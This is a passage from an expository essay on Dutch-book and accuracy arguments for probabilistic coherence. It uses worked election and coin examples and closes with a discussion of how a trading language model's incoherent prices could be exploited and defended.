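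Patrick Maher examined these versions in 1997 and concluded that they also fail. Howson and Urbach explained fairness as the absence of advantage to either side, and treated advantage as a basic notion to avoid mentioning utility. Maher argued that this doesn't work, because it is hard to see what an advantage could be if nobody prefers anything to anything else. Christensen's version also has to assume that beliefs that sanction several bets individually also sanction them together.

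Christensen responded in 2004 by restricting the argument to "simple agents", who care only about money and value every dollar equally. For these agents, incoherent beliefs imply that bets guaranteeing a loss are fair. Christensen concluded that the beliefs are defective in simple agents, and so must be defective in anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the step from simple agents to everyone else, because the example shows a defect only in the combination of beliefs and preferences.

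To isolate the role of beliefs, Schwarz imagines that any incoherent agent has a counterpart with identical credences that cares only about the money from whatever deal is in front of it. The counterpart takes each bet in a Dutch book and loses money overall. Its desires are odd but not irrational, and it always maximizes expected utility, so Schwarz concludes by elimination that the fault must lie in its credences, which the original agent shares. But as Schwarz admits, the counterpart doesn't care about its total winnings, so it is unclear why losing money overall is irrational for it. If it did care about the total, it would have a reason to refuse the last bet, which was Schick's objection.

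Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, draws a closer comparison with logic. A set of sentences is logically inconsistent if they cannot all be true however one interprets the non-logical words. By analogy, she counts an agent as incoherent if it would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims. The three election bets don't show incoherence in this sense, because they could make money if "A" and "B" stood for claims that could both be true. But suppose the system also has a credence of zero in "A and B" and gives the bettor a free ticket on it. If both claims were true, the system would collect $2 and owe $2, so it would still lose 10 cents, and the four bets together therefore lose whatever "A" and "B" mean.

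### Losses spread over time

The bets against an agent that does not conditionalize take place at different times, and Christensen argued in 1991 that this is crucial. Imagine a couple who share their money. One has a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow and the other 0.6. A bettor can sell the first a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for 70 cents and buy the same kind of ticket from the second for 60, and the couple lose 10 cents whatever the weather. This doesn't show that either is irrational, because people may reasonably disagree. Christensen thinks that a person's earlier and later beliefs are related in much the same way, and that they don't generally have to agree.

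A principle called Reflection, which Bas van Fraassen defended in 1984 with a diachronic Dutch book, shows why some such reply is needed. Under Reflection, an agent's present credence in A, on the supposition that it will later have credence r in A, should be r, so the agent must trust its future self. This is reasonable if the agent expects to conditionalize correctly on good evidence, but not if it expects to be impaired.

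William Talbott gives the example of a woman who had spaghetti last night and has a credence of 0.99 that she did. In a year she will have forgotten, and since she eats spaghetti about one night in ten, her credence will be 0.1. If she is sure of this now, a bettor can sell her a ticket for 99 cents that pays $1 if she had spaghetti last night, then buy it back next year for 10 cents, leaving her with a loss of 89 cents. But to satisfy Reflection, she would need a credence of 0.1 now in something she clearly remembers. Christensen's example is a drug that will convince the person who took it that he can fly. Reflection requires him to think, before the drug takes effect, that he will probably be able to fly.

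Hardly anyone thinks that these people should obey Reflection, so the question is what is wrong with the argument for it. Hitchcock (2004) suggests that the bettor may rely on information that the agent doesn't have, such as a memory of the dinner. But the drug in Christensen's example leaves memory intact, so this can't be the whole answer. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that agents who violate Reflection don't face a "sure loss" when the term is properly defined. The Dutch book for Reflection also fails under Mahtani's definition, while those for the probability axioms succeed. She leaves the case of conditionalization open.

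Christensen answers that beliefs at different times need not agree. This deals with all these cases but also undermines the Dutch-book argument for conditionalization. Skyrms and Armendt defend that argument by placing the inconsistency at a single time, between the agent's present credences and its present plan for changing them. Christensen replies that planning to change one's beliefs need not involve valuing any bets now. For example, affection may dispose someone to become confident, on hearing that a friend is trying to give up smoking, that she will succeed, but that person may still refuse to bet on it today.

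That reply works if the system is merely disposed to violate conditionalization, but less well if it has a considered plan to do so. In the election example, the system planned to adopt a lower credence in A than its own conditional credence required, and it regarded this as the right response to the news. It therefore had two opinions about what the news would show. The woman who will forget her dinner has only one opinion, because she predicts her future credence without endorsing it. The case against planning to violate conditionalization is therefore fairly good, even if the case for Reflection fails.

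### Propositions about one's own credence

Michael Caie (2013) raises a different challenge, in which coherence seems to make an agent less accurate. Let π be the sentence "The agent's credence in π is less than 1/2". π is true if the credence is below 0.5 and false otherwise. The credence therefore always differs from π's truth value by at least 0.5, and the best possible Brier score for π alone is 0.25, reached when the credence is exactly 0.5.

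At that credence π is false, so "not π" is true, and the most accurate credence in "not π" is 1. The total Brier score is then 0.25. But credences of 0.5 and 1 in a sentence and its negation are incoherent. A coherent agent's lowest possible total is 0.5, which it gets with a credence of 0.5 in each.

Betting gives a similar result. A bettor who knows that the coherent agent's credence in π is 0.5 can work out that π is false, then sell the agent a $1 ticket on π for 50 cents and buy a $1 ticket on "not π" from it for 50 cents. The agent loses $1 in total. The incoherent agent also loses 50 cents on π but loses nothing on "not π", which it correctly prices at $1. The converse Dutch-book theorem does not apply here, because its proof assumes that the agent's beliefs don't affect which outcomes are possible.

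*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* argues against dismissing π as a trick of self-reference. It attributes the problem to how philosophers formulate principles of introspection, on which an agent knows its own credences. A coherent agent that was certain of its own credence would know whether π was true, so its credence in π would have to be 0 or 1, but neither fits what π says. Restating introspection with a truth predicate makes the principle consistent. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues instead that a rational agent should suspend judgement about π.

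One can also reject Caie's standard of accuracy, which evaluates a credence partly by what holding it makes true. By that standard, an agent might have to believe an obvious falsehood because that would make many of its other beliefs accurate. If credences should respond to the evidence and not be chosen for their effects, the score of 0.25 is no reason to adopt incoherent ones. Caie's example weakens the assumption that laws established for ordinary propositions hold for all propositions, which Schwarz and Jeffrey both need. But it gives no reason to be incoherent about elections or stock returns, where the agent's credence doesn't determine the outcome.

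### What survives

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the argument succeeds for agents whose credences guide how they value options in the standard way. An incoherent agent of this kind judges each bet in some set to be fair even though the bets together are certain to lose, and anyone can discover this from the agent's credences and some logic. This is a defect, but it is not always worth removing, because an agent with limited time may have better things to do than look for subtle logical errors. Simon Huttegger (2013) likewise notes that violating the axioms need not be irrational all things considered.

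The guaranteed-loss argument is much weaker for beliefs that never guide a choice. Christensen's agents without preferences do seem mistaken if they think A more likely than "A or B", but their mistake is at least as obvious as any premise about the bets they would consider fair. Philosophers who want to explain the mistake without mentioning preferences have mostly used arguments from accuracy.

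The surviving argument can matter even if a language model has no preferences. Suppose a campaign donor uses the system's probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7 to decide how much to pay for contracts that depend on the election. The donor then values the same payoff at 80 cents in one contract and 70 cents in another. This gives the donor a reason to want coherent probabilities, but no reason to care whether the model produced them itself or a separate module corrected them.

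## Can coherence be justified without betting?

The accuracy argument against incoherent credences is based on distance from the truth rather than on bets or preferences. For any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth in every possible outcome, and philosophers say that the coherent set dominates the incoherent one. The argument also rests on the premise that it is irrational to hold dominated credences.

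The mathematics comes from a game with money. *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (Joyce, 1998) describes the game, which de Finetti and Savage designed. A player receives a dollar, names a number for each of several propositions, and later pays back a penalty, which can be the average squared difference between those numbers and the truth values. With that penalty, a player who names 0.6 for a proposition and 0.2 for its negation pays 10 cents if the proposition is true and 50 cents if it is false. Naming 0.7 and 0.3 would have cost 9 cents or 49 cents, a penny less in either case. De Finetti proved that for every incoherent set of numbers, some coherent set costs less whichever propositions are true.

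### Why the nearest coherent credences are always better

Let q be the point for an incoherent set of credences, p the nearest coherent point, and w the truth values in some possible outcome. The summed Brier score of q in that outcome is the squared distance |q − w|².

1. Both p and w belong to the coherent set, since certainty about a possible outcome is coherent. The set is convex, so it contains the whole line from p to w.
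2. If the angle at p between the directions to q and to w were less than 90 degrees, a short step from p towards w would lead to a coherent point nearer to q. But p is the nearest one, so the angle is at least 90 degrees. In symbols, (q − p)·(w − p) ≤ 0.
3. Expanding the square gives |q − w|² = |q − p|² + |p − w|² − 2(q − p)·(w − p). By step 2 the last term cannot lower the total, so |p − w|² ≤ |q − w|² − |q − p|².

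The score of p is therefore lower than the score of q in every outcome, by at least the squared distance between them.

In the election example, the nearest coherent credences are 0.467, 0.267 and 0.733. Each is a thirtieth away from the original, so the squared distance is 3 × (1/30)², or about 0.0033. If A wins, the summed score falls from 0.430 to 0.427. If B or neither wins, it falls from 0.830 to 0.827. The score falls by the same amount in every outcome because all three truth assignments lie in the plane that the credences move onto, so the angle is exactly 90 degrees.

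The guarantee covers only outcomes that the coherent set allows. If A and B both won, which the set rules out, the correction would raise the score from 0.83 to 0.893.

Dragonevskiy points out that the proof works for any closed convex set that contains every possible truth assignment, not just the full coherent set. So a program that uses projection to enforce only some of the laws of probability also improves the Brier score in every outcome, provided that the original credences broke one of those laws.

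### From penalties to accuracy

Joyce thinks the game, like the Dutch book, shows only that incoherent players waste money. He proposes treating a credence as an estimate of a truth value. An estimate can be better or worse without being exactly right. If a baseball player gets five hits, an estimate of three is better than an estimate of two. The penalty then measures how inaccurate the estimates are, and someone who wants true beliefs already has a reason to keep it low.

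This makes the choice of penalty harder to justify. De Finetti and Savage could use any penalty, because their player would want to minimize it whatever the rule. Joyce has to show that his rule measures inaccuracy. He rejects calibration as a measure, though Bas van Fraassen and Abner Shimony had used it in similar arguments for probabilism. Suppose that two of four claims are true. Credences of 1 in both true claims and 0.1 and 0 in the false ones are all closer to the truth than credences of 0.5 in all four, but only the credences of 0.5 are perfectly calibrated.

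Joyce instead lists six conditions that any measure of inaccuracy should meet, and proves that under any such measure, each incoherent set of credences has a coherent set that dominates it. Several conditions are hard to dispute, such as the one that moving a credence towards the truth value of its proposition, with the others fixed, must reduce inaccuracy. Others are more contentious, such as weak convexity, which requires that if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is less inaccurate than either.

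Weak convexity rules out measuring inaccuracy by the absolute difference between credence and truth value, and the argument would fail with that measure. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win and an agent gives each a credence of 1/3. Its errors are 2/3 for the winner and 1/3 for each loser, a total of 4/3. An agent that gives every candidate a credence of zero has a total error of only 1, whoever wins. The second agent's credences are incoherent, because one candidate is certain to win, but by this measure they dominate the first agent's coherent credences.

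### Proper scoring rules

Another reason to reject the plain difference is that it rewards dishonesty. Predd and colleagues consider someone with a credence of 0.6 in an event. Under the plain difference, this person expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6 but only 0.47 for reporting 0.65. Under the squared difference, the honest report has the lower expected penalty, 0.24 compared with 0.2425.

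A scoring rule is proper if honesty is always the unique best policy. Let s(1, x) be the penalty for reporting x when the event happens and s(0, x) the penalty when it doesn't. The rule is proper if, for every credence p, the expected penalty

p·s(1, x) + (1 − p)·s(0, x)

is smallest at x = p and nowhere else. (Many philosophers call such rules strictly proper, and use "proper" for rules that allow ties.) Predd and colleagues also require that the penalty vary continuously with x. The Brier score meets both conditions. So does the logarithmic score, which is −ln x if the event happens and −ln(1 − x) if it doesn't.

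Predd and colleagues prove that, under any proper scoring rule that adds up the scores for separate events, each incoherent set of credences is dominated by some coherent set. Their proof replaces squared distance with a Bregman divergence, a measure of separation that depends on the scoring rule. This measure may differ depending on the direction in which it is taken, but it satisfies the inequality used in the proof for the Brier score.

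They also prove the converse, that no other credences do at least as well as a coherent set in every outcome. Alan Hájek had objected that Joyce's argument needed this, for the same reason that the Dutch-book argument needs its converse. The proof follows quickly from propriety. If a coherent agent calculates expected penalties using its own probabilities, the expected penalty for its own credences is lower than any other set's. But a rival set that did at least as well in every outcome would have an expected penalty at least as low as the agent's, which contradicts propriety.

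Later theorems rely on weaker assumptions. In *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, Pruss reports that Richard Pettigrew announced a version that doesn't require the total score to be a sum of separate scores. Pettigrew's proof was flawed, but others have since found correct ones. Michael Nielsen's version also allows a coherent agent to expect other coherent credences to do as well as its own, as long as it expects every incoherent set to do worse. Pruss showed that conditions weaker than continuity are enough. For conditional credences, such as the probability of A given that B loses, *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) states that the same credences are coherent under every bounded, continuous, strictly proper rule as under betting.

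The assumption of propriety is harder to drop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes an objection by Ben Levinstein, who argues that the importance of a belief can depend on what happens. For example, a stranger's well-being matters much more to someone who goes on to marry that stranger. If the score weights beliefs by this varying importance, it is no longer strictly proper and the dominance argument fails.

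### Which correction?

Different proper rules can lead to different corrections. In the election example, the logarithmic score gives credences of about 0.462, 0.269 and 0.731, which differ slightly from the Brier correction. The table combines the outcomes "B wins" and "neither wins" because their penalties are the same.

| Credences in A, B, "A or B" | Brier, A wins | Brier, A loses | Logarithmic, A wins | Logarithmic, A loses |
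|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 (original) | 0.430 | 0.830 | 1.406 | 2.254 |
| 0.467, 0.267, 0.733 (Brier correction) | 0.427 | 0.827 | 1.382 | 2.261 |
| 0.462, 0.269, 0.731 (logarithmic correction) | 0.434 | 0.820 | 1.399 | 2.246 |

Each correction scores better than the original credences in every outcome under its own scoring rule, but not under the other. The Brier correction has a worse logarithmic score than the original if A loses, and the logarithmic correction has a worse Brier score if A wins. No coherent credences beat the original in every outcome under both rules.

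Aaron Bronfman first raised this objection, and Pettigrew (2018), in *Replies to commentators on Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, considers it fatal if all the proper rules are legitimate. One rule might be correct without anyone knowing which, in which case the agent is uncertain about the rule as well as the election, and no alternative is better in every case. Or accuracy might be too vague to single out one rule, so that one set of credences is definitely more accurate than another only when the legitimate rules agree. Pettigrew also considers letting each agent choose a rule, but sees no reason why an agent should have to. He solves the problem by requiring the distance between two sets of credences to be the same in both directions, which leaves only the Brier score.

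Joyce thinks this restriction is unnecessary. In his view, an agent can be irrational because better credences exist, even if it isn't obliged to adopt any particular ones. That seems right as a criticism, but it gives the agent little guidance on how to improve. Someone who has already chosen a scoring rule, as forecasters usually have, can use the correction that goes with it.

Even with a fixed scoring rule, the credences that dominate may not be the ones that the evidence supports. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson give the example of a trick coin with a known 0.7 chance of landing heads. An agent has a credence of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Under the Brier score, every pair of credences that dominates this pair has a credence in heads other than 0.7. The nearest coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.45, which would require the agent to give up its correct credence in heads. Keeping that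 credence and lowering the other to 0.3 does not produce a dominating pair, because the new pair scores 0.98 if the coin lands tails, which is worse than the original pair's 0.65.

Meacham reports that Pettigrew and Joyce answer such worries by arguing that accuracy can justify rules about evidence too. Pettigrew's argument for following known chances compares scores by their expected value under those chances instead of outcome by outcome. If the chance of heads is 0.7, the expected Brier score is 0.51 for the original credences, 0.465 for the nearest coherent ones, and 0.42 for credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.3 in tails, so the obvious repair is best. This answers the coin example, but it requires a stronger principle than dominance, and Pettigrew concedes that he has no reply to a sceptic who doesn't care about expected values under the chances.

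Dominance also assumes that the agent's credences don't affect the outcome, which is false in Caie's example. Joyce and Pettigrew accept this limit. Jason Konek and Levinstein instead argue that beliefs, unlike actions, should fit the world rather than shape it, so dominance should still apply to them.

### Does propriety favour coherence from the start?

Joyce criticized an earlier accuracy argument by Roger Rosenkrantz for assuming that rational agents minimize expected inaccuracy. An incoherent agent may have no single expected inaccuracy to minimize, because the value can depend on how the agent divides up the possibilities. Propriety raises a similar concern, because only coherent agents are guaranteed to expect their own credences to be the most accurate.

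Pruss develops this objection by describing an incoherent agent that can still make sensible decisions. Its credences are 0 for impossible events and 1 for certain ones, and if one event guarantees another, it never considers the first more likely. To value a gamble that never loses money, it adds up, over all possible amounts, its credence that the gamble will pay more than that amount. In the election example, it values the tickets on A and B at 50 and 30 cents separately, but values the pair at 70 cents, its credence in "A or B". It has given up the package principle, and the bettor can no longer sell it the pair for 80 cents.

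This agent could reasonably demand a scoring rule under which it, too, expects its own credences to score best. But no such rule can give the dominance result, because if some coherent credences scored better in every outcome, the agent would have to prefer them to its own. Pruss concludes that accuracy arguments provide some evidence for probabilism, but not very much.

Anyone who relies on this objection must reject the Brier score, the logarithmic score and every other continuous, strictly proper rule as a measure of accuracy. The objection is therefore much less useful to someone who already judges forecasts by one of those rules. For that person, the improvement is a mathematical fact, whether or not it proves anything about rationality.

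### Arguments from axioms

Two other families of argument avoid both Dutch books and scoring rules. Representation theorems, such as Savage's (1954), start from an agent's preferences among gambles. If the preferences are complete, transitive and satisfy several other axioms, there is a probability distribution and a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. These theorems cover agents with goals other than money and don't need a bettor. But they show only that the agent chooses as if it had coherent credences. Its credences might be incoherent, and it might combine them with its desires by some other rule. The theorems also start from preferences, so they don't help with an agent that has none.

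The physicist Richard Cox's 1946 theorem relies on neither preferences nor accuracy. Cox assumed that degrees of belief are real numbers, that the belief in "not A" depends only on the belief in A, and that the belief in "A and B" depends only on the belief in A and the belief in B given A. He also assumed that logically equivalent statements receive equal belief. Under these assumptions and some technical conditions, degrees of belief can be converted to probabilities by changing the scale. In 1999 Joseph Halpern showed that this result can fail without the technical conditions, using a counterexample with finitely many possibilities.

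Cox's theorem also allows credences to be rescaled into probabilities, which weakens it considerably as an argument for coherence. An agent whose credences are the squares of probabilities can satisfy Cox's assumptions. If A and B are mutually exclusive, it might have credences of 0.25 in A, 0.09 in B and 0.64 in "A or B", the squares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8. Those credences are incoherent, because 0.25 and 0.09 add up to 0.34. The theorem therefore supports a probabilistic structure of belief, but a separate argument is needed to show that the credences themselves should add up.

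### How much better is the coherent alternative?

Dominance shows only that, for each incoherent set of credences, at least one coherent set about the same events scores better in every outcome. Not every coherent set does. In the election example, raising the credence in "A or B" to 0.8 makes the set coherent and improves the Brier score if A or B wins, but worsens it from 0.83 to 0.98 if neither wins. Still, the incoherent system can't dominate even the dogmatist who is certain that B will win, because the dogmatist gets a perfect score of zero if B wins.

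The restriction to the same events is also necessary. Someone with credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation has a total Brier score of 0.52, and moving both to 0.5 lowers it to 0.50. Then dropping the opinion about the negation would lower the total to 0.25. Averaging the scores instead of adding them creates a different problem, because an agent whose only opinion is certainty about a tautology would get the best possible average.

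The guaranteed improvement can also be small compared with the value of knowing more. In the election, making the credences coherent lowers the system's Brier score by 0.0033. If A wins, raising only the credence in A, from 0.5 to 0.6, would lower the score by 0.09, or 27 times as much, even though it would make the credences even less coherent.

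## Is an incoherent agent exploitable, or only suboptimal?

An agent is exploitable if another party could make a guaranteed profit from its choices. It is suboptimal if it does worse than an available alternative, whether or not anyone profits. The accuracy argument concerns suboptimality, while the Dutch-book argument seems to show that incoherent agents are also exploitable. In *Incoherence without Exploitability* (2013), Brian Hedden argued that some incoherent agents are not exploitable, even if they care only about money and accept every bet that looks fair to them.

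### An incoherent agent with no book against it

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A. On the usual assumption that an agent's credences are the prices it will pay for bets, it would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A is true and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A is false. It would then have spent $1.10 on two tickets that together pay exactly $1.

Hedden rejects the premise. He thinks an agent should decide about bets as it decides about everything else, by maximizing expected utility. That means multiplying the value of each outcome by the credence in that outcome and adding up the results. If the ticket on A costs x dollars, the agent gains 1 − x if A is true and loses x if A is false. It therefore values the purchase at

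0.6(1 − x) − 0.5x = 0.6 − 1.1x.

This is negative when x is above 0.6/1.1, so the agent pays at most 54.5 cents. The same calculation gives a maximum of 45.5 cents for the ticket on not-A. The two prices add up to $1, and a coherent agent with credences of 0.545 and 0.455 would accept exactly the same bets. This agent is therefore safe from Dutch books, because coherent agents are.

In general, such an agent's price for a ticket on A is its credence in A divided by the sum of its credences in A and not-A. The price equals the credence only when that sum is 1. But the laws of probability are what require the sum to be 1, so an argument for those laws that equates prices with credences assumes part of its conclusion.

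Wroński and Godziszewski (2017), in *The Stubborn Non-probabilist*, worked out which incoherent agents escape in this way. An agent with credences between 0 and 1 must give contradictions zero credence, and its adjusted price for "A or B" must equal the sum of its adjusted prices for A and B whenever the two are mutually exclusive. Many agents fail this test. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win, and an agent has a credence of 1/3 in each candidate and 1/2 in each pair. Its adjusted price is 40 cents for a single candidate and 60 cents for a pair. A bettor can sell it two single tickets for 80 cents and buy the matching pair ticket from it for 60, gaining 20 cents whoever wins.

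The system in the election example has credences of 0.5 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.7 in "A or B". It is also exploitable if its credences in the negations are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3. Its credences in each claim and its negation then sum to 1, so the adjusted prices equal the credences and the bettor still gains 10 cents.

### Which outcomes should the agent count?

These calculations divide the possibilities into winning the bet and losing it. The system could instead use its credences in the atoms, which are 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.3 for neither, for a total of 1.1. A ticket on A wins in the first atom and loses in the other two, so the most the system would pay for it is 0.5/1.1, or 5/11 of a dollar.

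| $1 ticket | Price from credences in winning and losing | Price from credences in the atoms |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 5/11 (0.455) |
| B | 0.30 | 3/11 (0.273) |
| "A or B" | 0.70 | 8/11 (0.727) |

If ticket prices are computed from the atoms, the tickets on A and B together cost as much as the ticket on "A or B", and the Dutch book disappears. This works only because the system no longer uses its credence of 0.7 in "A or B" to bet. Its bets are then coherent, even if it still reports 0.7 when people ask about that event.

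Wroński and Godziszewski think the system isn't entitled to use this method. They argue that someone who buys a ticket on "A or B" needs to know how likely it is to win and how likely it is to lose, not how the winning outcomes are divided. They admit that this is debatable. Pruss (2014) considers a rule under which the agent uses the coarsest division of outcomes that keeps the value of each bet it is comparing constant within each part. If the system considers the three election bets together, it has to distinguish A, B and neither, so it values the package at minus 11 cents and refuses. If it considers them one at a time, it finds each bet fair, accepts all three and loses 10 cents. Under this rule, a bettor can exploit the system only by presenting the bets separately.

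### Pettigrew's two replies

Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, accepts that incoherent agents can sensibly follow expected utility, but he thinks they can also sensibly pay more for a ticket the more confident they are that it will win. His permissive reply allows an incoherent agent to follow either rule. The agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.5 may then pay $1.10 for a guaranteed dollar, and Pettigrew holds that credences are irrational if they even permit this.

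Each rule gives implausible results in some cases. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.99 in a claim and 0.99 in its negation. If credences were prices, they would have to pay £98 for a ticket that pays £100 if the claim is true, which is absurd when they are equally confident of losing the £98. The expected-utility rule sensibly sets the limit at £50. But suppose two people both have zero credence that tomorrow will be dry, while one has a credence of 0.01 in rain and the other 0.99. Neither gives any weight to losing a bet on rain, so the expected-utility rule requires both to pay £99 for a ticket that pays £100 if it rains, though surely the person with credence 0.01 may refuse.

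Pettigrew's other reply, which doesn't rely on a Dutch book, is that an incoherent agent that maximizes expected utility can prefer an option that is worse in every outcome. For example, the agent with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A might also have a credence of 1 in whatever is certain. If it can choose between $10 for sure and a contract that pays $9.50 if A is true and $9.40 if not, it values the sure payment at $10 and the contract at 0.6 × 9.50 + 0.5 × 9.40, or $10.40. It therefore chooses the contract, so someone who owes it $10 can save at least 50 cents by offering the contract as an alternative.

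Yet the same agent would refuse this exchange if someone described it as a bet that loses 50 cents if A is true and 60 cents if A is false, because the agent values that bet at minus 60 cents. So the agent is immune to Dutch books, but someone can still exploit it by letting it choose between final amounts.

Pettigrew proves that agents of this kind avoid all such choices exactly when their credences are coherent credences multiplied by a single positive number no greater than 1. An agent could, for example, have 0.9 times the coherent credence in everything, including certainties. To rule this out, Pettigrew brings back the rule that credences are prices, but only when an agent gives no credence to losing, which is the case where expected utility gave the absurd advice about rain. The agent in the example would then sell a guaranteed dollar for 90 cents.

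The proof relies on the agent using a coarse division when an option's value doesn't vary. If the agent with 0.6 and 0.5 always used the atoms, it would value the sure $10 at 1.1 × $10 = $11 and choose correctly. The election system could avoid the problem in the same way, but in both cases the agent must leave some of its own credences out of its decisions. Hedden is right that incoherence doesn't always allow a Dutch book, but an agent whose choices draw on all its incoherent credences can still end up with less than it could have had.

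### Degrees of incoherence

Whether an agent is open to a Dutch book is also a poor guide to how incoherent it is. Wroński and Godziszewski point out that if exactly one of three events will happen, credences of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.601 allow a Dutch book although they are almost coherent. The bettor earns a tenth of a cent. The agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.5 is much further from coherence but doesn't allow a Dutch book.

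Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, proposed dividing the guaranteed loss by the amount that one of the parties has to put at risk. In the election example, the system risks 50 cents on A, 30 on B and another 30 on the "A or B" ticket that it sells. It loses 10 cents out of $1.10, a rate of loss of 9.1%. The bettor risks $1.90 to gain the same 10 cents, a rate of profit of 5.3%. (The arbitrage profit of 3.3% divides by the total stake of $3.)

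The bettor's rate of profit and the agent's rate of loss can rank agents differently. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) compares credences of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 in three events, exactly one of which will occur, with credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. Both sets sum to 1.5. A bettor who sells the agent one ticket on each event gains 50 cents and risks $1.50, so the rate of profit is 1/3 in both cases. But against the uneven credences, the bettor does better by selling tickets on only the first two events. The agent pays $1.30 for tickets that return at most $1, so the bettor gains at least 30 cents while risking 70 cents, a rate of 3/7. The agent's highest rate of loss is 1/3 with either set of credences.

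Measures of this kind also depend only on the most profitable book. A system that makes the same mistake about ten unrelated elections gets the same score as one that makes it about a single election, because the ten books earn ten times the profit but need ten times the stake. That may be reasonable for a bettor with limited money, but it doesn't show how many of a system's answers to distrust.

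Schervish and colleagues also found that an incoherent agent can answer further questions without becoming more profitable to exploit. Suppose a system has credences of 0.4 that A wins, 0.2 that B wins and 0.2 that neither wins, which sum to 0.8 instead of 1. Asked how likely B is to win if A loses, the system can give any answer between 1/3 and 2/3 without changing the rate of profit. The ordinary formula divides the credence in B by the sum of the credences in B and neither. It gives 0.5 here, and its result always falls within the permitted range, so an incoherent system still has a reason to calculate conditional credences in the standard way.

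### Is it better to be less incoherent?

Few agents can expect to be perfectly coherent, so the philosopher Julia Staffel asked whether becoming less incoherent has any benefit. De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, show that, for suitable measures, certain ways of reducing incoherence always improve accuracy. If the system in the election example moves halfway to the nearest coherent credences, its credences become about 0.483, 0.283 and 0.717. Its Brier score then improves by 0.0025 whoever wins, which is three quarters of the improvement from moving all the way, and the arbitrage profit available against it falls by half.

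The result covers movement in particular directions. It does not mean that the less incoherent of any two agents is the more accurate one.

Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, objects to using susceptibility to Dutch books as a measure of how well credences guide action. He describes Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads but has a credence of 0.2 in heads and also 0.2 in tails. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. Joshua has to choose between two gambles:

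| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Expected value at the known chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

If Joshua relies on his credence in heads, he chooses G, the better gamble. If he relies on his credence in tails, he chooses F. After he moves to 0.5 and 0.5, he chooses F whichever credence he relies on, so the change that made him immune to Dutch books also makes him always choose the worse gamble. Credences of 0.2 and 0.794 would be open to a Dutch book, but they do at least as well as 0.5 and 0.5 in every choice between two bets on the coin, judged by the known chances. As with the earlier trick coin, the better repair is to keep the credence that matches the known chance and raise the other.

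### What a bettor would need

An agent that is open to a Dutch book loses money only if somebody who knows its prices makes the bets. Suppose a bettor sells the election system separate tickets on A and B for a total of 80 cents, expecting to buy "A or B" from it for 70. If the price turns out to be 85, the bettor loses 5 cents. Pruss (2019) distinguishes competitors who can read an agent's mind from the mix of gambles that nature happens to present. A way of thinking that works well against one may work badly against the other, so he doesn't think success against either tells us much about rationality.

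The election system also has to trade on both sides, buying two tickets and selling the third. For the bettor to make more than 10 cents, the system must keep making these trades without detecting that its account is shrinking.

Finally, the bettor must not have competitors. If one bettor can buy "A or B" for 70 cents and make a sure profit of 10, a rival will offer 71. Competition can push the price up to 80, at which point the system loses nothing. In *Safety in Markets*, the economists David Laibson and Leeat Yariv proved that in their model of a competitive economy, no consumer takes part in a series of trades that strictly reduces what they own, even if the consumer has unusual preferences and is mistaken about their own future behaviour. A monopolist could exploit the same consumer. The mechanism is similar here, although their theorem isn't about incoherent credences in elections.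 Competition protects the consumer from a sure loss, but not from buying the wrong thing at a fair price.

*How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), a review by Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig, found little evidence that incoherence harms people, which suggests that losses to exploitation are uncommon. This is roughly what one would expect if few people ever meet a bettor who knows their credences. The review is weaker evidence about bad decisions from which nobody else gains, because people who make them rarely find out what consistent beliefs would have led them to do.

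### Models without memory

A language model that trades would be easier to exploit than a person. A bettor can learn its prices beforehand by asking it thousands of questions. If the model starts each session with no memory of the others, it can't refuse the bet that completes a Dutch book or learn from its losses, unless somebody retrains it or gives it a record of earlier sessions.

The bettor can also profit from random variation in the answers. Suppose a model values the ticket on A at 47 cents in one session and 53 in another. The bettor buys from the first session, sells to the second and keeps 6 cents, even if the answers within each session are coherent. One might regard the sessions as separate agents, neither of them irrational, like Christensen's couple who disagree about the rain. The company whose account covers both trades still loses the 6 cents. Andrews raises a related difficulty,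 that it isn't clear whether a model's probabilities should agree when it plays different characters. He suggests giving it a fixed role for each batch of questions and testing coherence within that batch.

Andrews reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) found that language models' incoherent probabilities can be directly exploited with Dutch books. A bettor can therefore work out a winning set of bets from the model's answers, but can collect only if a developer has connected those answers to an account that trades on them.

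A developer who lets a model trade on its credences has simple defences against exploitation. The system could leave a margin between its buying and selling prices, or a separate program could record every trade and check new ones against the existing ones. Neither defence changes the model's credences. Exploitability therefore depends on the whole trading system, and a developer can reduce it without making the model more coherent.

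### Losses without a bettor

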